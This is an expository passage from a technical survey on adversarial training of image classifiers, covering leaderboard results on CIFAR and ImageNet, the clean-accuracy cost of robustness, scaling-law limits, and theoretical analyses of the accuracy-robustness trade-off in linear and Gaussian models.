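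The underlying network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was still first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

A model outside the leaderboard scores higher. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and reached just under 75% on CIFAR-10. The model also leads on CIFAR-100, though its advantage there is mostly in clean accuracy. Both CIFAR-10 leaders use TRADES with a ten-step attack rather than plain PGD training.

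| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Original PGD-trained network (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer ViT-L/2 (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Vision transformer ViT-L/2 (2025) | 82.45% | 44.07% |
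| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The ImageNet figures are from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). Both models were trained with only three PGD steps. The scores come from 1,000 test images, so chance could shift each by about three points either way.

Wang et al. (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a more robust ImageNet model than these two. It is a much larger vision transformer, trained on a web dataset of about a billion images, and it beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points, which puts it at roughly 70%. The highest entry on VanillaBench's ImageNet list is 62.12%, so the list omits this model.

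### The cost in clean accuracy

A robust network's clean accuracy says little about cost until someone compares it with a standard network, and papers on robustness rarely make that comparison. *VanillaBench* does so for all 186 robust models on RobustBench, in four groups or "tracks", each with its own dataset and budget. It subtracts a standard model's clean accuracy from the robust model's, using several choices of standard model:

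- the best, the median and the median of the ten best results on Papers with Code, a site that collected published scores, with and without models that used extra training data;
- the best result up to the year in which the robust model appeared;
- a standard network with the same architecture, or a similar one.

The table gives the mean shortfall in percentage points. The last column includes only robust models whose exact architecture also has a published standard accuracy, and the number of these models is in brackets.

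| Track | Models | Below best | Below median | Below matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |

The choice of standard model for comparison matters most on ImageNet, where using the median instead of the best nearly halves the accuracy gap. The best is CoCa, which was trained on billions of additional images and scores 91.0%, while the median is 82.6%. A robust network that trails CoCa by 18 points does so partly because it is smaller and was trained on less data, and it would trail CoCa even without adversarial training. Filtering out models trained on extra data leaves VanillaBench's best ImageNet score at 91.0%, but the filter relies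 on labels from Papers with Code, which VanillaBench acknowledges are imperfect.

The best available standard model is a reasonable reference for someone choosing a classifier to deploy, but comparing models with the same architecture comes closer to measuring the effect of the training method. On CIFAR-10, the gap with matched architectures is 7.6 points. This is close to the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues' wide network lost in an experiment that used the same architecture and training images for both methods.

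Matching by architecture is often inexact. For 94 of the 184 matched models, VanillaBench had no standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one as a proxy. It compares WideResNet-70-16, the architecture of many leading robust models, with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has a standard accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, also smaller, reaches 96.0%, so the largest of the three networks has the lowest baseline. Under the ℓ2 budget, one robust model appears to beat its standard counterpart by 0.40 points, but with exact matches only, every robust model is less accurate than its counterpart by at least 0.84 points.

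Even when a robust model and a standard model have exactly the same architecture, their training may differ. Many recent robust models were trained on millions of synthetic images, while their standard counterparts were not. For several ImageNet architectures, VanillaBench also uses the standard model's accuracy from the original training recipe rather than from an improved later one, which makes the loss of clean accuracy look smaller.

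The averages include models that don't represent PGD training well. One CIFAR-10 entry is a five-layer network trained for provable robustness, and its clean accuracy of 44.73% makes the average loss of clean accuracy look larger. Others are failed defences with almost no robustness under AutoAttack, and their clean accuracy of over 90% makes the average loss look smaller.

The ten most robust models on each track average 5.9 points less clean accuracy than the best standard model on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 5.7 less on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget, 21.2 less on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 less on ImageNet. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues is only 3.7 points below the best standard CIFAR-10 score of 99.50%. It is also one point more accurate on clean images than the standard WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench includes for comparison, which scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under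 attack.

Combining a robust network with a standard one can recover some of the lost clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which does this, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The leading single network has about one point more robust accuracy but eight points less clean accuracy.

### What larger networks and more images changed

Most progress since 2017 has raised clean and robust accuracy together. Three RobustBench entries from the same 2020 study show how. WideResNet-70-16, trained on the CIFAR-10 images alone, reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. With additional real photographs, it reached 91.10% and 65.87%. The smaller WideResNet-28-10, trained with additional photographs, reached 89.48% and 62.76%. The extra photographs therefore added nearly nine points of robust accuracy, and the larger network added about three.

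Real photographs that resemble CIFAR-10 are limited, so researchers generated more images with diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. The quality of the generated images mattered more than their number. In 2021, WideResNet-70-16 reached 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy with 100 million synthetic images. Two years later, the same architecture reached 93.25% and 70.69% with half as many images from a better generator. The training recipes also differed, so the generator may not account for the whole gain.

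Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of synthetic images more cleanly by training the same vision transformer for the same number of epochs and changing only the proportion of synthetic images. With real CIFAR-10 images alone, the model reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With 90% synthetic images, both rose by about 17 points, to 94.4% and 73.8%. They attribute the benefit to reduced overfitting, which is a particular problem for transformers on small datasets.

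The other experiments produced smaller gains. Moving from 85 million to 302 million parameters added 0.9 points under AutoAttack, and tripling the smaller network's training time added 1.2. The larger network, with five times the usual training time, scored 3.7 points higher than the original small one.

They also found that cutting the weight TRADES gives to robustness from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.1% to 95.2% and robust accuracy slightly, from 70.7% to 71.2%. Poorly chosen settings may therefore explain some of the clean accuracy that robust networks lose.

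### Is there a ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this growth can go. They trained wide residual networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, in 233 combinations of network and dataset. For perfect synthetic images, they fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. When they converted this remaining loss to accuracy, they got a plateau at about 90% on CIFAR-10. Getting close to it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as their best model used. By their estimate, that is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

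According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its amount of training data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same compute, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder.

To explain the plateau, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three members of the team tried to classify the altered images. Assuming people would classify all the remaining images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, almost the same as the projected plateau. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had, for example, made a horse look like another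 animal.

An attack within 8/255 can therefore change what a small image shows, and a classifier that correctly labels the changed image is still marked wrong. Excluding invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it still misclassifies 1,902 images that people could usually recognise.

The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The human study had three participants, all from the research team, and its images were altered to fool the network rather than people. A different network would have produced different images. The plateau is extrapolated from networks whose robust accuracy was no higher than the low 70s.

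Later results do not settle whether the ceiling exists. Wu and colleagues' transformer beat Bartoldson and colleagues' best model by 1.3 points with fewer and lower-quality synthetic images, so a scaling law fitted to wide residual networks may not hold for other architectures. The transformer still scored 15 points below the projected plateau. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models and found that ten times as much training data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3 points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by about 13. But their attacks included visible masks and changes of style with no limit on size, and most of the models had no adversarial training, so these results cannot show whether there is a limit at 8/255.

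## What does adversarial training do to a linear classifier that can be solved exactly?

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score, w · x + b, and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if negative. The worst perturbation of its input has a simple formula, so we can calculate the best robust weights directly and compare them with the standard ones.

### The attack subtracts the size of the weights from the margin

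Write the label y as +1 or −1. The margin of an example is m = y(w · x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. The dual-norm rule applies to the margin as well, and for a linear classifier it is exact. Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, input i can take at most ε|wᵢ| off the margin, so

worst-case margin = m − ε‖w‖₁.

Under an ℓ2 budget ρ, the worst-case margin is m − ρ‖w‖₂. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, expresses the same fact as a distance, with an input lying |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₁ from the decision boundary in the ℓ∞ norm. Rescaling w and b together doesn't change this distance, so robustness depends only on the direction of w and the boundary's position.

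Adversarial training of a linear classifier with the cross-entropy loss minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

The formula resembles an ordinary ℓ1 weight penalty, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss. But here the norm is inside the loss, so its effect can fade, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. Each example pushes ‖w‖₁ down with a force of ε times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class under attack. That probability is 99.3% at a worst-case margin of −5 but only 0.7% at a margin of 5, where the example hardly affects the size of the weights. An ordinary penalty pushes equally hard in both cases. When the classifier can't reach large positive margins, the adversarial term stays strong and makes underfitting worse.

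Goodfellow and colleagues saw this difference when they trained deeper networks on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set.

### Two Gaussian classes under an ℓ2 attack

Suppose the two classes are equally common and each forms a Gaussian cloud. Class +1 has its centre at μ and class −1 at −μ, and both have the same covariance matrix Σ. If Σ is diagonal, its entries are the variances λᵢ of the individual inputs. With b = 0, the margin follows a normal distribution with mean w · μ and variance wᵀΣw, so

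clean accuracy = Φ( w · μ / √(wᵀΣw) ),

robust accuracy = Φ( (w · μ − ρ‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The weights with the highest clean accuracy are Σ⁻¹μ, and standard training approaches their direction as the data grow. The weights with the highest robust accuracy are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ρ.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves this for any budget smaller than ‖μ‖₂, the budget at which the attacker can make the two clouds coincide. Kumano writes the budget as ε√d for d inputs, and credits closely related formulas to earlier work, including *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020).

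With a diagonal Σ, the standard weight on input i is μᵢ/λᵢ and the robust weight is μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ). Adversarial training therefore multiplies each standard weight by λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), which is close to 1 when the input's variance λᵢ is far above τ and close to 0 when it is far below.

The reason is that standard training gives an input a large weight when it has little noise, even if the two classes barely differ on it. That is sensible on clean data, but an attacker can move the input much further than its natural noise does, and the large weight turns that movement into a large change in the score. The formula treats the attack like extra noise of variance τ in every direction, which affects low-noise inputs much more than noisy ones.

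When μ = (1, 0.3), the variances are 1 and 0.01, and τ = 1, the robust weights have length 0.5816, so the budget ρ is also 0.5816.

| | Standard weights | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1/1, 0.3/0.01) = (1, 30) | (1/2, 0.3/1.01) = (0.50, 0.30) |
| Mean margin, w · μ | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0.5 + 0.089 = 0.589 |
| Standard deviation of margin | √(1 + 9) = 3.162 | √(0.25 + 0.0009) = 0.501 |
| Clean accuracy | Φ(10/3.162) = Φ(3.16) = 99.9% | Φ(0.589/0.501) = Φ(1.18) = 88.0% |
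| Loss of margin to the attack, ρ‖w‖₂ | 0.5816 × 30.02 = 17.46 | 0.5816 × 0.5816 = 0.338 |
| Robust accuracy | Φ(−7.46/3.162) = Φ(−2.36) = 0.9% | Φ(0.251/0.501) = Φ(0.50) = 69.2% |

A classifier using only the second input would label 99.9% of clean examples correctly, because the class centres lie three standard deviations from the boundary. But that distance is only 0.3, so an attacker with a budget of 0.58 can push a typical example from 0.3 to −0.28, well inside the other class. Using only the first input gives just 84.1% clean accuracy, but the same attack moves a typical example from 1 to 0.42, which is still on the correct side of the boundary.

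The robust classifier doesn't drop the second input completely. Using the first input alone would give 66.2% robust accuracy, three points less than the best weights give.

### The change in sensitivity

For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the weight vector w. The standard weights are about 50 times as long as the robust ones, but rescaling the weights changes no prediction, so it is fairer to compare the classifiers after scaling both to a mean margin of 1. The standard weights are then (0.10, 3.00) and the robust weights are (0.85, 0.50).

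On this scale, adversarial training cuts the length of the gradient from 3.0 to 0.99. Sensitivity to the second input falls to a sixth, while sensitivity to the first rises more than eightfold. The gradient turns by 57°, away from the precise second input and towards the widely separated first input. This turn accounts for all of the loss in clean accuracy and all of the gain in robustness.

How much it costs depends heavily on the budget. With the same two classes and smaller values of τ, the formulas give:

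| Budget ρ | Robust weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of standard weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | (0.99, 15.0) | 99.9% | 96.4% | 95.9% |
| 0.29 | (0.91, 2.73) | 96.6% | 82.9% | 66.8% |
| 0.58 | (0.50, 0.30) | 88.0% | 69.2% | 0.9% |

At a budget of 0.15, the best robust classifier already gives the second input half the weight that standard training does, but its clean accuracy is less than 0.04 points lower. The standard weights maximize clean accuracy, and the accuracy curve is flat at its maximum, so a small change in their direction barely lowers it. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) proves the corresponding result for ℓ∞ attacks on Gaussian classes: for small ε, the loss of clean accuracy grows at most in proportion to ε².

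### Why no other classifier does better

For Gaussian classes, a curved boundary would not avoid the loss of accuracy. The proof uses the strongest attack on the robust weights h, which shifts each example by −yτh, a vector of length ρ. This moves the centre of class +1 from μ to μ − τh, which equals Σh because (Σ + τI)h = μ. In the example, the centre moves from (1, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.003), so the attacker uses part of the budget to nearly remove the second input's mean and the rest to halve the first's.

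An attacker can use this shift against any classifier, linear or not. The shifted data are two Gaussian clouds with centres ±Σh, and the standard classifier for them, which is also the best possible one, has weights Σ⁻¹Σh = h. No classifier can therefore exceed 69.2% on the shifted data. Since h reaches 69.2% against every attack within the budget, it is also the optimal robust classifier.

Dan and colleagues also state the result for other norms. The attacker moves the centres as close together as the budget allows, with distance measured relative to the spread of the clouds. The best robust classifier is the one that would be best without an attack if the centres were in their new positions.

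### When clean accuracy survives

Kumano proves that the best robust weights lose clean accuracy at a positive ℓ2 budget exactly when the signal μ lies along directions with at least two different variances. Adversarial training shrinks each weight by the factor λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), so if every direction that carries signal has the same variance, all the weights shrink by the same factor and w keeps its direction. With both variances equal to 1 in the example, standard training would give (1, 0.3) and adversarial training with τ = 1 would give (0.5, 0.15). These two classifiers make identical predictions. Directions that carry no signal have zero weight, so their variances don't matter.

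This result assumes equally common classes. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) shows that when class sizes are unequal, robustness lowers clean accuracy even if all variances are equal, because the boundary has to move. Suppose a single input has class centres at 1 and −1 and a variance of 1, and 90% of examples belong to class +1. The best clean threshold is −1.10. An attack that can shift the input by up to 0.5 effectively moves the centres to 0.5 and −0.5. The input then provides weaker evidence, so the class frequencies count for more and the best threshold moves to −2.20. The gradient keeps its direction, so the fall in clean accuracy from 93.0% to 91.1% comes entirely from the change in threshold.

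The solution also depends on the attack's norm. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a diagonal Σ, the attacker moves every class centre towards zero by ε on each input, stopping at zero. The robust weight on input i is then (|μᵢ| − ε)/λᵢ with the sign of μᵢ, or zero if |μᵢ| is at most ε. In the running example, ε = 0.3 sets the second input's weight to zero, whereas the ℓ2 attack only reduced it. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that in this setting adversarial training preserves clean accuracy only if all the nonzero entries of μ have the same size, whatever the variances, which they consider implausible in real data.

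### What Kumano proves about transformers

Kumano mainly studies in-context learning, in which a transformer uses labelled examples in its prompt to classify a new input without changing its weights. The analysis uses linear transformers, which omit the softmax step of ordinary attention. Each task uses the same two Gaussian classes, randomly rotated, and the attacker may alter only the new input.

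A linear transformer with enough layers can compute the robust weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ for each rotation from clean examples. It needs at most one layer for each distinct variance among the directions that carry signal. Kumano proves that adversarial training across many tasks brings the transformer's robust error on unseen tasks arbitrarily close to the best possible, given enough tasks and enough examples per prompt. Standard training does not achieve this, even with unlimited data, if the directions that carry signal have at least two distinct variances. The loss in clean accuracy also persists with unlimited data under this condition.

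The simulations used 100 inputs, with ten distinct variances among those carrying signal, and 1,000 examples per prompt. The standard transformers averaged 98.4% clean accuracy and 45.1% robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained ones averaged 94.0% and 77.6%. Six-layer transformers with ordinary attention followed the same pattern on real images reduced to a few hundred numbers each. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% and raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%.

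### One reliable feature and many weak ones

An ℓ∞ attack can erase a signal that is spread thinly over many inputs, even if the signal is strong in total. Dan and colleagues compare two problems with d inputs of variance 1. In one, the class centre is 6/√d on every input; in the other, it is 6 on one input and 0 on the rest. The best classifier for either problem misclassifies about one clean example in a billion. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d, which is 0.06 when d is 10,000, no classifier does better than chance on the spread-out problem, while the best classifier for the concentrated problem still makes almost no errors.

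*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) combines both kinds of signal in one problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent normal variables with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label with only 51.2% accuracy. The average of the weak features also has mean ηy, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d, or 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier has to use this average to exceed 95% clean accuracy.

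An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which makes a classifier that averages these features wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of the first feature, which is ±1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict binds every classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

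pδ / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the bound on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. The classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which meets the bound exactly.

The proof considers the single attack that shifts every weak feature by −2ηy. Afterwards the weak features look exactly like clean ones from the other class, so a classifier cannot tell an attacked example from a clean example on which the first feature happens to be wrong. Let q be how often it sides with the first feature when the two sources of evidence conflict, and s how often it goes against both when they agree. Then

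clean error = (1 − p)q + ps,

accuracy under this attack = pq + (1 − p)s.

Following the first feature in a conflict is a mistake on clean data, where conflicts are rare, but correct under attack, where conflicts make up a share p of the examples. Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pq + p²s/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, this is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, which proves the bound. With s = 0 and p = 0.95, the classifier gains 19 points of accuracy under attack for every point of clean accuracy it loses.

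The limit comes from the distribution, so more training data would not remove it. Researchers dispute whether natural images contain a conflict this sharp.

Tsipras and colleagues also work out what training does here, using a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with a loss that penalises small margins. Standard training puts most of the weight on the weak features and gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training with a budget ε between 2η and 1 gives the weak features no weight, because a positive weight wᵢ on a weak feature adds ηwᵢ to the mean margin while the attacker subtracts εwᵢ, which is at least twice as much. The resulting classifier is 95% accurate with or without the attack, and its gradient points along one input instead of being spread over 10,000.

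Linear classifiers trained to separate handwritten 5s from 7s showed a similar pattern. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used no pixel below a certain correlation. The accuracies listed for this experiment are unreliable because one classifier's robust test accuracy is higher than its clean accuracy, which is impossible.

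### What a linear model cannot show

The gradient of a linear score is w at every input. The loss gradient varies in length across examples, but it always lies along the same line. The same holds for Kumano's linear transformers once the prompt is fixed. The collapse that FGSM training can cause in deep networks therefore does not occur in these models.

With two classes, the Jacobian of the score has a single row, so a linear classifier has exactly one sensitive direction both before and after adversarial training. Training can rotate that direction, but it can't change the number of sensitive directions or make the classifier respond to different patterns in different images, as it can in a deep network.

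A linear score also has the same slope everywhere, so the classifier can't become less sensitive to a pattern near the training images without becoming less sensitive to it across the whole input space. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with a hidden layer doesn't have this restriction, because with enough units it can represent a function that is nearly constant around each training image and changes steeply in between. Such a function wouldn't help with the Gaussian classes above, which overlap after the attack, but it could help wherever the gap between classes is wider than twice the budget. Training isn't guaranteed to find it.

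## Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem, with one reliable feature and many weak ones, in which no classifier can score high both with and without the attack. Nobody has settled whether robustness must reduce accuracy on photographs. Researchers have attributed the loss of accuracy to the images, the number of training examples, the type of classifier and the training method, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists several competing explanations.

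### TRADES

TRADES comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from an identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an attack within the perturbation budget can push across its decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' wide network has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. Its robust error is therefore 54.2%, the sum of 12.7% clean error and 41.5% boundary error.

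TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second, weighted by β, measures how far an attacker can move the network's prediction from its prediction for the unaltered image. The label y appears only in the first term. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, PGD training trains it to label the altered image "cat", while the β term only trains it to give the altered image the same prediction as the original, even if that prediction is "dog".

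The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, under 20-step PGD.

| Network | β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 39.50% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 28.31% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

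Raising β from 1 to 6 on the wide network lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raises robust accuracy by 7.5 points. As β grows, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. On the smaller network, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.

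This is the trade-off for one training method on one training set, so it doesn't show that robustness must reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer became both more accurate and more robust when they lowered β from 6 to 2.

### Do the classes lie too close together?

Zhang and colleagues also give a simple case in which robustness requires giving up accuracy. Inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive every ε. A classifier that matches these labels is always right on clean inputs, but every point is within ε of the opposite class, so an attacker can always cause an error. A classifier that labels every point positive is right half the time, with or without the attack, and no classifier is more robust.

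The usual argument that robustness need not cost accuracy is that people recognise images after small perturbations, so a robust and accurate classifier of photographs must exist. This argument is weaker at 8/255, because Bartoldson and colleagues' human study found that some CIFAR-10 images attacked at that budget no longer show their original class. Such images limit robust accuracy but don't force clean accuracy down, since a classifier can keep the original label for every perturbation within the budget unless real images of another class also lie within it.

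In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Closest test and training pair | Closest pair within the training set | Budget ε |
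|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

(The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.)

Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the largest perturbation allowed, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. On CIFAR-10, images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart, so an image perturbed by up to 0.031 stays within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic.

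The proof assumes that the rule has access to every possible image of each class, and the measured distances are weak evidence about images outside the datasets. This is because an ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single value, and two different photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere. Data from Tsipras and colleagues' problem would also look well separated in any sample of realistic size. The problem has 10,000 weak features, and two examples from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 2 on at least one of them, while the budget is 0.06. Yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the underlying distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee robustness on the full distribution, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test sets.

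Training may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows this with a family of problems that each have a perfectly robust classifier. One learning algorithm always finds a perfectly accurate linear classifier for these problems, but that does not mean the robust classifier can be learned.

### Too few training images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require far more examples than clean accuracy when the data come from two Gaussian classes with equal noise on every input.

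Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, the class centres are +1 and −1 on each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as its weights. Each weight is then 1 plus noise of size 5/√n, where n is the number of examples. On a new input the noise in the weights mostly cancels, so the mean margin is about 10,000 for any n. But an ℓ∞ attacker subtracts ε‖w‖₁, in which nothing cancels. For ε = 0.5:

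| Training examples | Mean margin | Margin lost to the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | 99.99% | 0.00% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 100.00% | 56% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 100.00% | 99.6% |

When the noise is about as high as it can be while one example is still enough for clean accuracy, the number of examples needed for robustness grows like ε²√d. No learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, its expected robust error stays close to one half. In experiments on SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

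This explains low robust accuracy, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) offers a mechanism for that by showing that adding correctly labelled examples to a small training set can make predictions worse.

The setting is linear regression, with a learner that picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 2) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 2. The learner picks (0, 0, 2), which is wrong only in the first weight. Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1. The shortest fit becomes (½, ½, 2), which halves the error in the first weight but makes the second weight wrong too. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 9, the expected squared error rises from 1 to ¼ + 9/4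 = 2.5. One more example, (1, −1, 0) with label 1, would give the exact weights.

Adversarial training also adds altered copies of the training images. If this mechanism is at work, the drop in accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and PGD training shrank with more labelled images.

They also tested robust self-training, in which a standard classifier labels extra images and a new network then trains robustly on all the images. With 500,000 extra images, PGD training improved from 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy to 91.8% and 58.5%. A standard network reached 95.2% clean accuracy without the extra images and 96.4% with them. The gap in clean accuracy between standard and PGD training on the same images therefore shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6, so more than half of it remained.

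The extra images need no human labels because much of robustness is keeping the same prediction when the input is perturbed. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust risk into two parts, accuracy and stability under perturbation, and only the accuracy part depends on labels.

But more data doesn't always narrow the gap. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for Gaussian and binary data that extra examples can widen the gap between robust and standard models before narrowing it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that more data can even lower a robust model's clean accuracy.

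### Too simple a classifier

A trade-off can also arise because the classifier is too simple. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, describes data in which every input is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 22,500 inputs, their sum favours the correct class by 450 on average, with a standard deviation of 150, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can shift the sum by 11,250. A classifier that uses a single input withstands the attack but is only 51% accurate. No linear classifier gets its robust error close to zero.

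Rounding each input to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up undoes the attack completely and gives 99.9% accuracy in both cases. A slightly more complex classifier therefore avoids the trade-off that linear classifiers face here. Schmidt and colleagues found that rounding also removes the need for extra examples on data of this kind. A similar thresholding layer helped on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

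In Nakkiran's other construction, the label is the result of a very hard computation on most of the input coordinates, and one additional coordinate reveals the label with a signal of size ε. A standard classifier reads that coordinate. An attacker can erase the signal, so a robust classifier has to do the computation, which can take exponentially longer.

Some evidence from real networks fits this account. Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks could learn the digits under standard training but not under adversarial training. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that more complex models tended to be better at resisting PGD and three other gradient attacks. But the pattern did not hold for an attack that uses only the network's scores, so gradient masking could explain part of the result.

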